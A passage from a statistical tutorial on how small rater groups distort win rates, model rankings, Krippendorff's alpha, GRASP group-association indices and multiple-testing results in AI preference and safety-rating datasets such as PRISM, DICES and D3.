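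This adjustment is quick, but it needs a value for the intraclass correlation, and 12 raters are too few to estimate that precisely. Bowyer and colleagues tested a fuller alternative on clusters of related questions. Their model gives each cluster its own success rate, which varies around an overall rate, and estimates the overall rate and the amount of variation together. Of the methods they compared, it was the only one with correct coverage across sample sizes. Clustered standard errors, which still use the normal approximation, had coverage that was too low in small samples. An analyst can use the same model for win rates by treating each rater as a cluster.

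### From pairs of models to Bradley–Terry scores

Kirk and colleagues obtained 42,306 comparisons from PRISM's opening turns, an average of 201 per pair of models. The average would have been about 229 if every model had replied. A group that supplies 5% of the data has about ten comparisons per pair.

With 201 independent comparisons, a 60% win rate has a Wilson interval of 53% to 67%. With ten, the interval is 31% to 83%, and even the interval for eight wins out of ten would just include 50%. A group with so few comparisons therefore provides almost no evidence about any single pair of models.

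The Bradley–Terry model gets more out of the same data by assuming that each model i has a single score βᵢ and that the scores determine every pairing:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

If two models have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning a comparison between them. A model whose score is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so analysts usually set the average score to zero. They then choose the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable. With these scores, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

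Fitting a score to each model makes use of indirect evidence. If model A beats B and B beats C, the fitted scores imply that A would beat C, even if no rater in the group compared A with C. The scores replace 210 separate win rates with 20 free parameters, and every comparison involving A or C helps to estimate the difference between their scores.

When K models are of similar quality and each pair has m independent comparisons, the estimated difference between two models' scores has a variance of 4/m if it uses only their direct comparisons. The Bradley–Terry estimate, which uses the comparisons from all pairs, has a variance of 8/(mK). With 21 models and ten comparisons per pair, it is as precise as an estimate from 105 direct comparisons, and the standard error drops from 0.63 to 0.20.

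Comparisons from the same PRISM turn are dependent, which raises the variance by a factor of 5/3 and the standard error to 0.25. When two models are nearly even, the margin on the win rate is about 12 percentage points either way, compared with 31 for the direct comparisons. People's consistent likes and dislikes widen the margin further.

The extra precision depends on the assumption that one score describes a model against every opponent. If a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent that cycle, and the fitted scores average it out. Separately, a model that wins or loses all its comparisons gets an infinite fitted score, the same failure that gives seven unanimous raters a zero-width interval. Adding a few imaginary wins and losses to each pair fixes this. A more elegant solution is a hierarchical version of the statistical model, which lets a small group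 borrow information from the overall scores.

### How PRISM ranked its models

For their published rankings, Kirk and colleagues used a related method called Pairwise Rank Centrality. In this method, a hypothetical person starts with one model and is repeatedly offered another chosen at random. They switch with a probability equal to the new model's win rate against the current one. A model's score is the long-run share of time the person spends with it.

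The method estimates the same scores as Bradley–Terry when the Bradley–Terry assumption holds. Under that assumption, the chance of switching from model i to model j is proportional to wⱼ/(wᵢ + wⱼ), where wᵢ = e^βᵢ. If the time spent with each model is proportional to its w, moves from i to j are as frequent as moves from j to i, so the shares of time stay constant. A small sample makes both methods' estimates noisy.

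Some arbitrary choices also affect the rankings. Kirk and colleagues treated scores within five points of each other as a tie and added a small prior that pulls every pairing towards an even match. The prior affects a pair with seven comparisons more than one with 168, so it makes models look more evenly matched in small samples. When they tried other ways of combining the ratings, including a maximum-likelihood version of the Elo ratings used in chess, the resulting rankings had Kendall's tau correlations of 0.8 to 1.0. At 0.8, two rankings of 21 models put about 21 of the 210 pairs in opposite orders. The disagreements were mostly in the middle of the rankings.

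### Why small changes in score move models many places

A ranking doesn't show the distances between models, which can be tiny in the middle of the table. If the 21 models' scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best model would be nearly one unit above average, and in a group of four it would be people's first choice about 44% of the time. This is close to the 45% in PRISM, which is how often US participants chose their most popular model first in the turns where it appeared.

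With scores spread like this, the models ranked 10th and 11th are about 0.06 apart, so the better one wins 51.5% of the time. To move from 11th to 8th, a model's score must rise by 0.18, which would raise its win rate against an average model from 50% to 54.5%. In a random sample of 50 PRISM participants, the standard error of a model's score is about 0.21, so a typical sampling error can move a mid-ranked model three places.

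One way to calculate a confidence interval for a model's rank is to resample whole raters a thousand times, rank the models each time and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the model's ranks. This is easy but works poorly when scores are close together, because each resample adds more noise to the noise already in the data. Models at the top of the table can also only fall, so their resampled ranks are biased towards worse positions.

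Another way is to put an interval on the difference in score between a given model and each of the other 20, then count how many are clearly better and how many are clearly worse. If four are clearly better and four clearly worse, the model's rank could be anything from 5th to 17th. This approach is cautious and leaves models unordered when the data can't separate them.

The table below shows win rates and rank intervals for samples of different sizes, calculated from the Bradley–Terry variance with the 5/3 correction and a standard deviation of 0.5 between models. Kirk and colleagues published the counts.

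| Participants | Comparisons per pair | People who scored each model | Win rate needed to separate two models | Rank interval for a model in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,246 | 168 | 791 | 53% | 9th to 13th |
| 500 | 67 | 317 | 55% | 8th to 14th |
| 100 | 14 | 63 | 60% | 5th to 17th |
| 50 | 7 | 32 | 64% | 4th to 18th |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 79% | nearly the whole table |

These figures understate the uncertainty because they don't account for the same person tending to favour the same model repeatedly. They also use an ordinary 95% interval for each of the 20 differences, so the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is greater than 5%. Widening the intervals to correct for this extends the range for 100 participants to about 3rd to 19th.

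Readers should also check the actual level of a published interval. In their comparison with Chatbot Arena, Kirk and colleagues described the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of their resamples as a 95% interval, but that range contains only 90% of the resampled values.

### Do PRISM's regional shifts exceed chance?

PRISM's second case study examined how much model rankings depend on who is in the sample. Kirk and colleagues drew 100 participants at random, calculated the scores and repeated this 1,000 times. Collective preference was spread fairly evenly across the ten leading models in these samples, so which of them came first depended largely on which participants were drawn. The team concluded that almost any model could rank highly in the smallest samples.

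Kirk and colleagues also ranked the models separately for participants from each region and compared the results with the overall ranking. Llama-7b fell seven places in Asia, mistral-7b rose seven in Africa and palm-2 dropped four in the United States. The researchers presented these shifts as differences between groups, alongside the spread from random samples of 100 people. To judge whether region contributed to the shifts, one needs to know how much ranks change in random samples of the same size as each region's group.

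PRISM has 60 participants born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, but the rankings use only the 83% of participants with a balanced set of conversations. If that proportion holds in each region, the Asian ranking is based on about 50 people and the African ranking on about 98. The 100-person samples are therefore a fair comparison for the African ranking, but they make the Asian ranking look more stable than it is.

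Under the table's assumptions, chance alone would move a model ranked in the middle by seven or more places in roughly 3% of random samples the size of Asia's and 0.5% of those the size of Africa's. If the models' scores lie closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.35, the figures rise to about 10% and 3%.

Llama-7b's fall in Asia is unremarkable given how many shifts were possible. A 3% probability would be moderately strong evidence if someone had predicted the fall in advance, but Kirk and colleagues highlighted some of the largest movements across 21 models and nine main regions. Three of those regions (Asia, the Middle East and Canada) have 60 participants or fewer. If about a dozen models in each are close enough to the middle of the ranking to move this far, there are 36 opportunities at roughly 3% each, so we would expect about one such shift by chance.

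Mistral-7b's rise in Africa is harder to explain by chance, though the calculation is too sensitive to the spread of scores to be conclusive. The smallest of the three shifts, the four-place drop in the US ranking, may be better supported. About 280 US-born participants contribute to that ranking, and in random samples of that size a middling model would move four or more places only about 2% of the time. A four-place drop in a large group can therefore be stronger evidence than a seven-place drop in a small one, which is easy to overlook in a chart of places gained and lost.

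The published data allow a much better test than the rough calculation above, which assumes that scores are smoothly spread and that individual participants don't consistently favor particular models. An analyst could draw many random sets of about 50 participants from the whole dataset, rank the models in each set, and record the largest shift in rank. If seven-place shifts are common, geography isn't needed to explain llama-7b's shift.

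A shift that passed such a test might still reflect what people in a region chose to talk about rather than their tastes. Kirk and colleagues found that zephyr-7b did well in conversations on controversial subjects and less well on free topics, while claude-2 showed the opposite pattern.

### When a small sample chooses for everyone

In the third PRISM case study, Kirk and colleagues examined what happens when a sample of people picks one model for a whole population. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the US sample, found the model with the highest average rating among them and then calculated how the wider US sample rated that model. They repeated the draw many times to see how often each sample size led to a good or bad choice. They did the same for the UK, and also measured success by how often people made the chosen model their first choice.

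Smaller samples were more likely to lead to the choice of a model that the population rated lower. Larger samples appeared to have first-order stochastic dominance over smaller ones, meaning that for any target average rating, a larger sample is at least as likely to lead to the choice of a model that reaches it.

Much of this is because the top model's lead is partly luck. Suppose that people's average ratings of the same model differ with a standard deviation of 25 points on the 100-point scale. If ten people are drawn and about six of them rate a given model, its average rating has a standard error of about 10 points. If all 21 models were equally good, the winner would typically be about 19 points above the rest by chance. With 100 people, that lead shrinks to about 6 points. A developer who asks a dozen members of a minority group for their favourite model faces the same problem, and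 the winning model's average rating will nearly always be too high.

Kirk and colleagues then drew samples of 100 people from only men, only White participants or only people aged 45 and over. Sampling only men gave worse results for the US population than sampling from everyone. Both samples had 100 people, so sample size can't explain the difference.

More oddly, samples of 100 White people appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than representative samples of 100, but the non-White population was worse off. A restricted sample could do better on average if its members agree more with one another, because their average ratings would be less noisy. White participants also make up most of the population whose ratings count. The result could equally be an accident of who took part. All the draws come from the same few hundred US participants, so repeating them many times describes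 that pool precisely but does not reduce the uncertainty about the country as a whole. Kirk and colleagues warned that their samples were too small to be representative on characteristics they had not measured, and that the differences might be artefacts of this.

The results were similar in the UK sample and when the team filled in ratings for models that a participant never saw. This makes it less likely that missing ratings produced the results, but it adds no people to the small groups.

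Even a perfect choice of model would have left many people dissatisfied. The most popular US model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others.

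## Measuring agreement within and between small groups

A group's unsafe rate or win rate is an average, so it doesn't measure how much its members agree with one another. Suppose everyone in one group calls the same half of the conversations unsafe, while the members of another group each pick a different half. Both groups have an unsafe rate of 50%, but only the first group has a shared view that a developer could follow. Two groups can also have the same level of internal agreement and very different averages. For example, both could be unanimous on every conversation, with one group calling five times as many unsafe as the other.

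### Alpha, XRR and GAI for four raters

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

The observed disagreement, Dₒ, is the share of rater pairs who give an item different labels, averaged over the items. The expected disagreement, Dₑ, is the chance that two ratings differ if one draws them at random from all the group's ratings. If u of a group's n ratings are "unsafe" and the rest are "safe", then:

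Dₑ = 2u(n − u) / (n(n − 1))

Cross-replication reliability (XRR) has the same form, but each pair consists of one rater from group A and one from group B. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, derived it from Cohen's kappa, an older measure for two raters, to compare repeated rounds of data collection. Its expected disagreement uses each group's own unsafe rate:

Dₑ = p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A)

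The group association index (GAI), which Prabhakaran and colleagues introduced in GRASP, is a group's alpha divided by its XRR with everyone else. A value above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders, and a value below 1 means that they agree with each other less.

In this invented example, A1 and A2 belong to one group, and B1 and B2 to another:

| Conversation | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
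|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 2 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| 3 | unsafe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| 4 | safe | unsafe | safe | safe |
| 5 | safe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| 6 | safe | safe | safe | unsafe |

Each group has six "unsafe" verdicts out of 12, so both have the same average and the same Dₑ, 72/132 or 0.545. A1 and A2 differ on two of the six conversations, which gives an alpha of 1 − 0.333/0.545 = 0.39. B1 and B2 differ on four, which gives an alpha of −0.22, so they agree less than chance would predict.

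Each conversation has four cross-group pairs, making 24 in total, and ten of these disagree, so Dₒ is 0.417. Dₑ is 0.5 and XRR is 0.17. Group A's GAI is 0.39/0.17, or 2.33.

A single verdict can remove this apparently strong group association, even when group A's own verdicts stay the same. If B1 had called conversation 5 safe, XRR would be 0.33 and group A's GAI would be 1.17. If instead B2 had called conversation 1 safe, XRR would be zero and the GAI would be undefined.

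### What small groups do to these measures

Nine raters who all judge the same 350 conversations form 36 pairs, which gives 12,600 paired comparisons. The pairs overlap because each rater belongs to eight of them. In a group of k raters, each rater belongs to 2/k of the pairs, which is half in a group of four, 22% in a group of nine and 9% in a group of 23.

Suppose that alpha and XRR are both 0.20 and one member of the group starts answering without regard to the conversations, while keeping the same overall unsafe rate. Alpha falls to 0.10 in a group of four, 0.16 in a group of nine and 0.18 in a group of 23. XRR falls half as much, because in a group of k the careless rater is in 2/k of the pairs within the group but only 1/k of the pairs with outsiders. The GAI therefore falls from 1 to 0.67, 0.88 and 0.95 respectively.

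A rater who is consistently stricter than the others also lowers alpha. The review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists this as a drawback, because alpha does not separate systematic bias from random error. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe a variant of Dₑ that reduces the effect of strictness by holding each rater's unsafe rate fixed.

Alpha also depends heavily on the base rate, the overall share of "unsafe" verdicts, which is itself uncertain for a small group. If 90% of pairs agree and half of all verdicts are "unsafe", alpha is 0.80. If only 5% of verdicts are "unsafe", 90.5% of pairs would agree by chance, so 90% agreement gives an alpha of about −0.05.

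Measures that ignore chance agreement have the opposite weakness. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) measured the distance between pairs of raters from their answers to 24 safety questions. US raters were closer to one another (0.030) than Indian raters were (0.064). But raters who nearly always answer "safe" will be close to one another even if no two of them object to the same conversation.

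The same experiment showed that raters do not always agree with themselves. Of the nineteen people who took part in two rounds four months apart, eleven contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times. Ten contradictions are few among what were probably thousands of repeated answers, but the highest count was 3,199. Such inconsistency lowers both alpha and XRR, and a small group can easily have a disproportionate amount of it.

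### The GRASP permutation test

A group of nine will often have an unusual alpha by luck, so Prabhakaran and colleagues compared each result with those of random groups of the same size. For the nine Asian women in DICES-350, the permutation test works like this:

1. Calculate alpha from the nine women's verdicts, which gives 0.073.
2. Keep every rater's 350 verdicts together, but shuffle the demographic profiles among the 104 raters. The label "Asian woman" now belongs to nine random people.
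3. Calculate alpha for those nine people.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times to see how alpha varies among random groups of nine.
5. If the real value is below the median of the shuffled values, the p-value is the share of shuffled values below it. Otherwise, it is the share above it.

The same steps apply to XRR and GAI. The shuffle keeps each rater's verdicts together and doesn't change which conversations the raters judged, so the test accounts for the dependence that makes ordinary formulas misleading.

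However, the last step makes the p-values too small. A random group's result can be unusually high or low, and the test counts only the side on which it falls. At a cutoff of 0.05, a random group therefore has a 10% chance of appearing significant. Doubling the p-values would correct this.

The null hypothesis is that a group's agreement is unrelated to its members' demographic profiles, so the group behaves like a random draw from the same pool. Rejecting it does not show why the group differs. A low alpha can come from three careless raters who happen to share a label, or from a real division of opinion among the group's members. The test also holds the conversations fixed, so it does not show whether the result would recur on others.

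A significant result for an intersectional subgroup does not show that the intersection matters. Because the test shuffles race and gender together, an effect of race alone could make Latine women stand out. Shuffling gender within each racial group would test whether gender matters among Latine raters.

A non-significant result is equally limited. In a group of four, shuffled values vary so much that even extreme disagreement can pass as chance.

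### Agreement in DICES-350

Neither age nor gender produced a significant result on its own. These are some of the results for race and for race combined with gender, with an asterisk for p < 0.05 before any correction for the number of tests:

| Group | Raters | Pairs within group | Alpha | XRR | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latine raters | 22 | 231 | 0.215* | 0.189* | 1.139* |
| White raters | 25 | 300 | 0.145 | 0.159* | 0.908 |
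| Latine women | 12 | 66 | 0.238* | 0.199* | 1.196* |
| Black women | 16 | 120 | 0.213* | 0.188 | 1.130* |
| White women | 16 | 120 | 0.114* | 0.152* | 0.752* |
| White men | 9 | 36 | 0.218* | 0.173 | 1.262* |
| Multiracial men | 9 | 36 | 0.190 | 0.182 | 1.043 |
| Asian women | 9 | 36 | 0.073* | 0.134* | 0.540* |
| Multiracial women | 4 | 6 | 0.041 | 0.131 | 0.312 |

White men's was the only GAI in DICES-350 that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

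Multiracial women have the lowest alpha and GAI in the table, but with four raters neither is significant. White men and multiracial men have nine raters each, so their results are compared with the same distribution of random groups. The alpha for White men (0.218) was outside the range expected by chance, while the alpha for multiracial men (0.190), less than 0.03 lower, was within it. If one of the nine White men had answered without regard to the conversations, the group's alpha would have been about 0.17, close to that of the whole pool.

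All these values are low. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Ignoring "unsure" answers, two White men would agree on about 62% of conversations by chance, and an alpha of 0.218 means they agreed on about 71%. Prabhakaran and colleagues attributed the group's cohesion to its strong preference for "safe". That preference explains why an average of 84% of White men chose the group's most popular label, but it doesn't explain their relatively high alpha, which already corrects for how often the group chose each label.

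The GAI of 0.540 for Asian women also has more than one possible explanation. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggested that the group contains subgroups that agree more with outsiders. A few inconsistent raters would have much the same effect. If c of a group's k members ignore the conversations when they answer and the rest agree with each other as much as with outsiders, the GAI is (k − c − 1)/(k − 1). With three such raters in a group of nine, the GAI would be 0.63. If the other raters' alpha were 0.175, the group's alpha would be 0.073.

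To separate inconsistency from a distinct shared view, one can use the normalized XRR that Wong and colleagues also defined. It divides XRR by the square root of the product of the two groups' alphas. When the groups have similar unsafe rates, the result estimates r, the correlation across conversations between the judgements that the two groups would give on average. It follows that:

GAI of group A ≈ √(α_A/α_B) / r

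A group can have a high GAI because its view differs from everyone else's or because its members are more consistent. Because r cannot exceed 1, a group's GAI can be below 1 only if the group is less consistent than the others.

If the remaining raters have an alpha of 0.17, the correlation r is about 0.9 for White men, so their average judgements closely track everyone else's. For Asian women the estimate is 1.2, which is impossible for a correlation and must come from sampling error or the approximation. There is no sign in these figures that Asian women share a view that differs from the other raters'.

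Prabhakaran and colleagues also compared ways of dividing the pool by the highest GAI in each. The maximum was 1.05 for age, 1.07 for gender, 1.14 for race and 1.26 for race combined with gender, so they recommended prioritizing race and gender in recruitment. But the highest of ten noisy values will usually exceed the highest of two or three, especially when the ten come from smaller groups, so the ranking would favour finer divisions even if demographics had no effect.

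### Confidence intervals for alpha

Analysts usually resample the data to get a range of plausible values for alpha, which a permutation test does not provide. As with averages, resampling conversations shows how much the estimate might vary with a different set of conversations, while resampling raters does the same for a different set of people. Claims about White men in general therefore require resampling raters, but standard software for alpha resamples items, which here are conversations.

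Even for items, the usual intervals for Krippendorff's alpha are too narrow. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (Hughes, 2022) showed that for numerical ratings, alpha estimates the intraclass correlation for items. The customary bootstrap resamples the items and recalculates Dₒ each time, but keeps Dₑ at its original value. This ignores the uncertainty in Dₑ and makes the interval much too narrow unless alpha is small.

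The 2021 paper that introduced Hughes's software, *krippendorffsalpha*, had defended keeping Dₑ fixed and reported good results. It also reported that 95% intervals from Krippendorff's recommended procedure contained the true value only 74% of the time. When Hughes later recalculated Dₑ in every resample, coverage improved but remained too low, because drawing a few items with replacement produces many duplicates, which reduces variation.

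One of Hughes's examples has four raters and 12 items, with a few ratings missing. Alpha is 0.74, with a customary interval from 0.46 to 1.00. The raters disagree badly about one item, and without it alpha rises to 0.86. Alpha also tends to be too low with so few items. DICES-350 has enough conversations to make that bias negligible, so its main uncertainty comes from the raters.

Resampling raters creates a worse problem with duplicates. If the bootstrap draws the same person twice, the two copies agree on every conversation. In a resample of k raters, a share 1/k of the pairs consists on average of a person and their own copy. This raises the average alpha across the resamples to about α + (1 − α)/k:

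| Group | Raters | Published alpha | Average alpha with duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiracial women | 4 | 0.041 | 0.28 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.18 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.30 |
| Black raters | 23 | 0.193 | 0.23 |
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.17 |

Duplicates do not inflate XRR, because a group member and an outsider are always different people. A bootstrap that ignores duplicates would therefore give Asian women an average GAI of about 1.3 instead of 0.54, making the least cohesive of the nine groups look unusually cohesive.

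The remedy is to leave out every pair that consists of two copies of the same person. Another option is the jackknife, which Hughes recommends for items. Applied to raters, it leaves out one person at a time and recalculates alpha, so it never creates duplicates. If α₋ᵢ is the value without rater i, the standard error is:

√( (k − 1)/k × Σ(α₋ᵢ − mean of the α₋ᵢ)² )

To generalize to both new raters and new conversations, an analyst can run the jackknife once over raters and once over conversations, then add the two variances. The resulting interval is slightly wider than necessary, but no method is reliable with only four raters.

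Some researchers resample individual ratings. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) treats repeated runs of a language model as "raters" and draws single ratings from the whole table for each bootstrap sample. *k-Rater Reliability* resamples ratings within each item and recommends having about 20 or more. Neither method keeps one person's ratings together, so neither shows how much a group's alpha depends on who took part.

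The analyst also needs data that identify each rater. Alpha requires only the number of raters who gave each label to each item, and the online *K-Alpha Calculator* computes it from these counts. If a dataset contains only the counts, the analyst cannot resample raters or leave them out.

### D3: thousands of raters, few shared posts

D3, the collection of offensiveness ratings from eight world regions, has 4,309 raters from 21 countries and 4,554 posts. Prabhakaran and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or more out of 5 as "offensive". Each person rated one batch of about 35 posts, so there were about 130 batches, each with roughly 33 raters, about four of them from each region.

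Agreement requires two people to have rated the same posts, so the number of such pairs matters as much as the number of raters. The pair counts below assume that each batch had a similar mix of people, and the asterisks again mark p < 0.05 before correction:

| Group | Raters | Pairs who shared a batch | Alpha | XRR | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 551 | about 900 | 0.143* | 0.110 | 1.307* |
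| Sub-Saharan Africa | 530 | about 800 | 0.142* | 0.104 | 1.361* |
| Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) | 540 | about 900 | 0.087* | 0.087* | 1.002 |
| Sinosphere, aged 50 and over | 104 | about 30 | 0.137 | 0.061* | 2.225* |
| Genders other than man or woman | 41 | about 6 | 0.209 | 0.096 | 2.172* |

The regional results are much better supported than anything in DICES-350, since each draws on ratings from more than 500 people. However, the published shuffling procedure is not ideal for them. Every post had at least three raters from each region, but the procedure shuffles profiles across the whole pool, so its random groups lack this even spread. Shuffling within batches would preserve the spread.

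The GAI of 2.172 for people of other genders is far weaker evidence. It is based on about six pairs of raters who each rated 35 posts, which provides only 210 paired comparisons. The small number of posts alone gives the group's alpha a margin of roughly 0.14 either way. Dividing by the published XRR then gives a GAI anywhere from about 0.7 to 3.6, without counting the uncertainty from having so few people. Prabhakaran and colleagues' text lists this result among those that survived correction, but their tables mark it as significant only before correction. They cited it as a reason to prioritize recruiting non-binary raters, which would help establish whether the result is real.

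The ratio adds further instability because its denominator, XRR, is close to 0.1 in D3. For people of other genders, the GAI would be 1.8 if XRR were 0.02 higher and 2.75 if it were 0.02 lower. For older raters in the Sinosphere, alpha is unremarkable and the high GAI comes from an XRR of only 0.061. The difference between alpha and XRR is easier to interpret than the ratio and remains finite when XRR is zero. It is 0.08 for these older raters, 0.11 for people of other genders and 0.03 for North Americans.

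### Removing a few raters can reverse the result

In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) applied the GRASP measures to political groups in the United States. One of their datasets contained 5,000 online comments in batches of 20, and the same five people rated every comment in a batch. The researchers then removed 17 of at most 1,250 raters because of low quality scores, 12 of them Republicans, and repeated the analysis.

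Among Republican men, alpha rose from 0.155 to 0.372 and the GAI from 0.70 to 1.36, so a group that had seemed internally divided now appeared unusually cohesive. Some increase was inevitable because the quality score favours people who agree with others, but a robust result would not have reversed.

When Pandita and colleagues removed 25 raters from the other dataset, of offensive YouTube comments, seven significant results disappeared and seven new ones appeared. They noted that this was about the number of false positives to expect, and advised against reading the p-values as significance in the usual sense. They called how many raters each group needs for each item "a critical open question".

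### Are 20 raters per item enough?

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, proposed answering that question with a measure of polarization instead of alpha. The measure, nDFU (normalized distance from unimodality), is calculated from a bar chart of how many raters chose each point on an ordered scale. If opinion has a single peak, the bars get shorter with distance from the tallest one. nDFU is the largest rise between neighbouring bars when moving away from the peak, divided by the height of the peak. If 14 raters say "safe", 2 "unsure" and 4 "unsafe", the rise is 2 and nDFU is 2/14, or 0.14. An even split between the two ends of the scale gives 1.

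Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos then asked how much polarization any grouping of raters could explain. For each comment, they searched for the group of at least three raters with the lowest nDFU. If even that group is polarized, no division of these raters can account for all the disagreement. They called the remainder inherent polarization. They found it in two datasets of toxic and hateful comments with about five or six raters per comment, but found none in DICES.

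The absence of inherent polarization in DICES follows from arithmetic and is not evidence about its conversations or demographic groups. DICES raters choose from three labels, so any five raters include either three who chose the same label or three who all chose different labels. Both kinds of trio have an nDFU of zero. On a five-point scale, any 11 raters include three who gave the same rating.

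To attribute polarization to a known group, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos introduced a score called apunim:

apunim = (group's average nDFU − average for random groups) / (1 − average for random groups)

A positive score was interpreted as a sign that the group disagrees with others, and a negative score as a sign that it is divided internally. The formula gives the reverse, since a group that is more divided than random groups gets a positive score. In DICES-350, the score was 0.066 for Asian raters and −0.043 for Black raters, so Asian raters were more divided than chance would predict and Black raters less. This is consistent with their alphas in GRASP, which were lower for Asian raters (0.145) than for Black raters (0.193).

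The significance test has a more serious problem. As the paper describes it, a t-test compares the group's score with the average of 100 random partitions. That average is so precise that a score only 0.2 standard deviations from it would count as significant, and about 84% of random groups are at least that far away. The published tables have too many non-significant groups for this to be exactly what the software does, but the p-values need checking before anyone relies on them. A permutation test would avoid the problem, but Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found it too slow.

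Their claim that 20 raters per item suffice comes from repeated sampling. They drew 30 samples at each size, starting at three raters, and plotted how much the average polarization varied. The variation fell steeply at first and only slightly after about 20 raters.

Adding raters brings diminishing returns for nearly every average. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, adding a fourth rater reduces it by 13%, and adding a 21st reduces it by only 2%. Going from 20 raters to 80 still halves it. An extra rater can therefore become less worthwhile before the estimate is precise enough for its purpose.

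Twenty raters are too few for many purposes. In the example with 14, 2 and 4 raters, the sampling error in nDFU is typically about 0.17, which is larger than the estimate. If 6 of 20 raters call a conversation unsafe, the Wilson interval for the true share runs from 15% to 52%. Averaging over many conversations reduces these errors, but not the part caused by the raters' consistent leanings.

The 20 raters are also the total for each item, not the number in each group. Split across the five racial categories in DICES-350, they would average four per category. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos themselves say that nDFU is undefined for groups of two and barely useful for groups of three. Twenty raters per category would require 100 per item, nearly all the raters in DICES-350.

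The two researchers acknowledged that only DICES has enough raters per item to test the claim. Their overview of the data appears to swap the two DICES samples, giving 70 to 76 raters per conversation for DICES-350 and 123 for DICES-990. Their more detailed statistics match the numbers to the correct samples, and include the 19 people whom the DICES team had removed for careless work.

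## Testing many subgroups at once

Taken alone, the 34-point gap between Black and White raters in the "lynching tree" conversation has a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that if the two populations did not differ, about two samples in a hundred would show a gap at least that large. But DICES-350 has 350 conversations and five racial groups, which form ten pairs. An analyst who compares every pair in every conversation makes 3,500 comparisons, and up to 175 of them would have p-values below 0.05 even if race were unrelated to raters' judgements.

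The conversation makes light of lynching, which was a reason to expect this gap before seeing any ratings. An analyst who had named the gap in advance could fairly treat it as a single comparison, but one who found it by scanning the ten pairs should multiply the p-value by ten, which gives 0.2.

### How the number of tests grows

DICES-350 has three age groups, two genders and five racial groups. Adding every combination of two or three attributes brings the total from ten groups to 71, and an analyst can compare each of them with everyone else on several statistics. Prabhakaran and colleagues examined only 20 groups in DICES-350 and 54 in D3, but with seven statistics for each group, they still ran 518 tests.

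Comparing models further multiplies the number of results. Ranking PRISM's 21 models in each of its nine main regions gives 189 positions, any of which could look surprising.

In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) divided the raters in DIVE, the dataset of AI-generated images, into 30 groups by ethnicity, age and gender. They assessed how closely each group's harm scores follow the severity of the content, using five measures against a standard from expert raters and seven against one from the rest of the crowd. This makes 360 values across the 30 groups. Their main text reports permutation tests at the 5% level and mentions no correction for the number of comparisons.

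If no group differs and m independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^m. This is 64% for 20 tests and 95% for 60. On average, 20 tests produce one false finding and 60 produce three.

Corrections for multiple testing control one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in a set, or family, of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of significant findings that are false, counted as zero when no findings are significant. An analyst who keeps the false discovery rate at 5% and reports 20 differences should expect about one of them to be false. If no groups differ, every significant finding is false, so the two rates are equal.

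### Three corrections on the same six p-values

Suppose six groups are compared with everyone else and the p-values, in order, are 0.004, 0.009, 0.027, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.400. Five of them are below 0.05. The table gives the cutoff that each p-value faces under three corrections, with an asterisk where the method declares the result significant:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
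|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0083* | 0.0083* | 0.0083* |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100* | 0.0167* |
| 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250* |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333* |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests and applies the result to all of them. Only one p-value passes.

Holm's method goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 divided by the number of tests not yet declared significant. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here the divisor is six for the first test, five for the second and four for the third. The third p-value, 0.027, is above 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so only the first two results are significant. Holm's method controls the family-wise error rate as Bonferroni's does and never finds fewer significant results, so there is little reason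 to use Bonferroni's except that it is easier to do by hand.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. Its cutoff for the k-th smallest of the six p-values is k × 0.05/6. The analyst finds the largest p-value that meets its cutoff, here 0.030, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. This includes the result at 0.027, even though it misses its own cutoff of 0.025. If there were no real differences, six tests would produce an average of 6 × 0.030 = 0.18 results at or below 0.030, which is 4.5% of the four results declared significant. Also declaring the result at 0.045 significant would raise that figure to 5.4%, above the 5% target.

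The 5% applies to the list as a whole, so the result at 0.030 is more likely to be a false positive than the one at 0.004. The outcome also depends on which tests are included. If the analyst added five comparisons with tiny p-values, the result at 0.045 would rank tenth of 11, its cutoff would rise to 0.0455, and it would pass. The analyst therefore has to choose the family of tests before looking at the results.

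### Overlapping groups and the largest statistic

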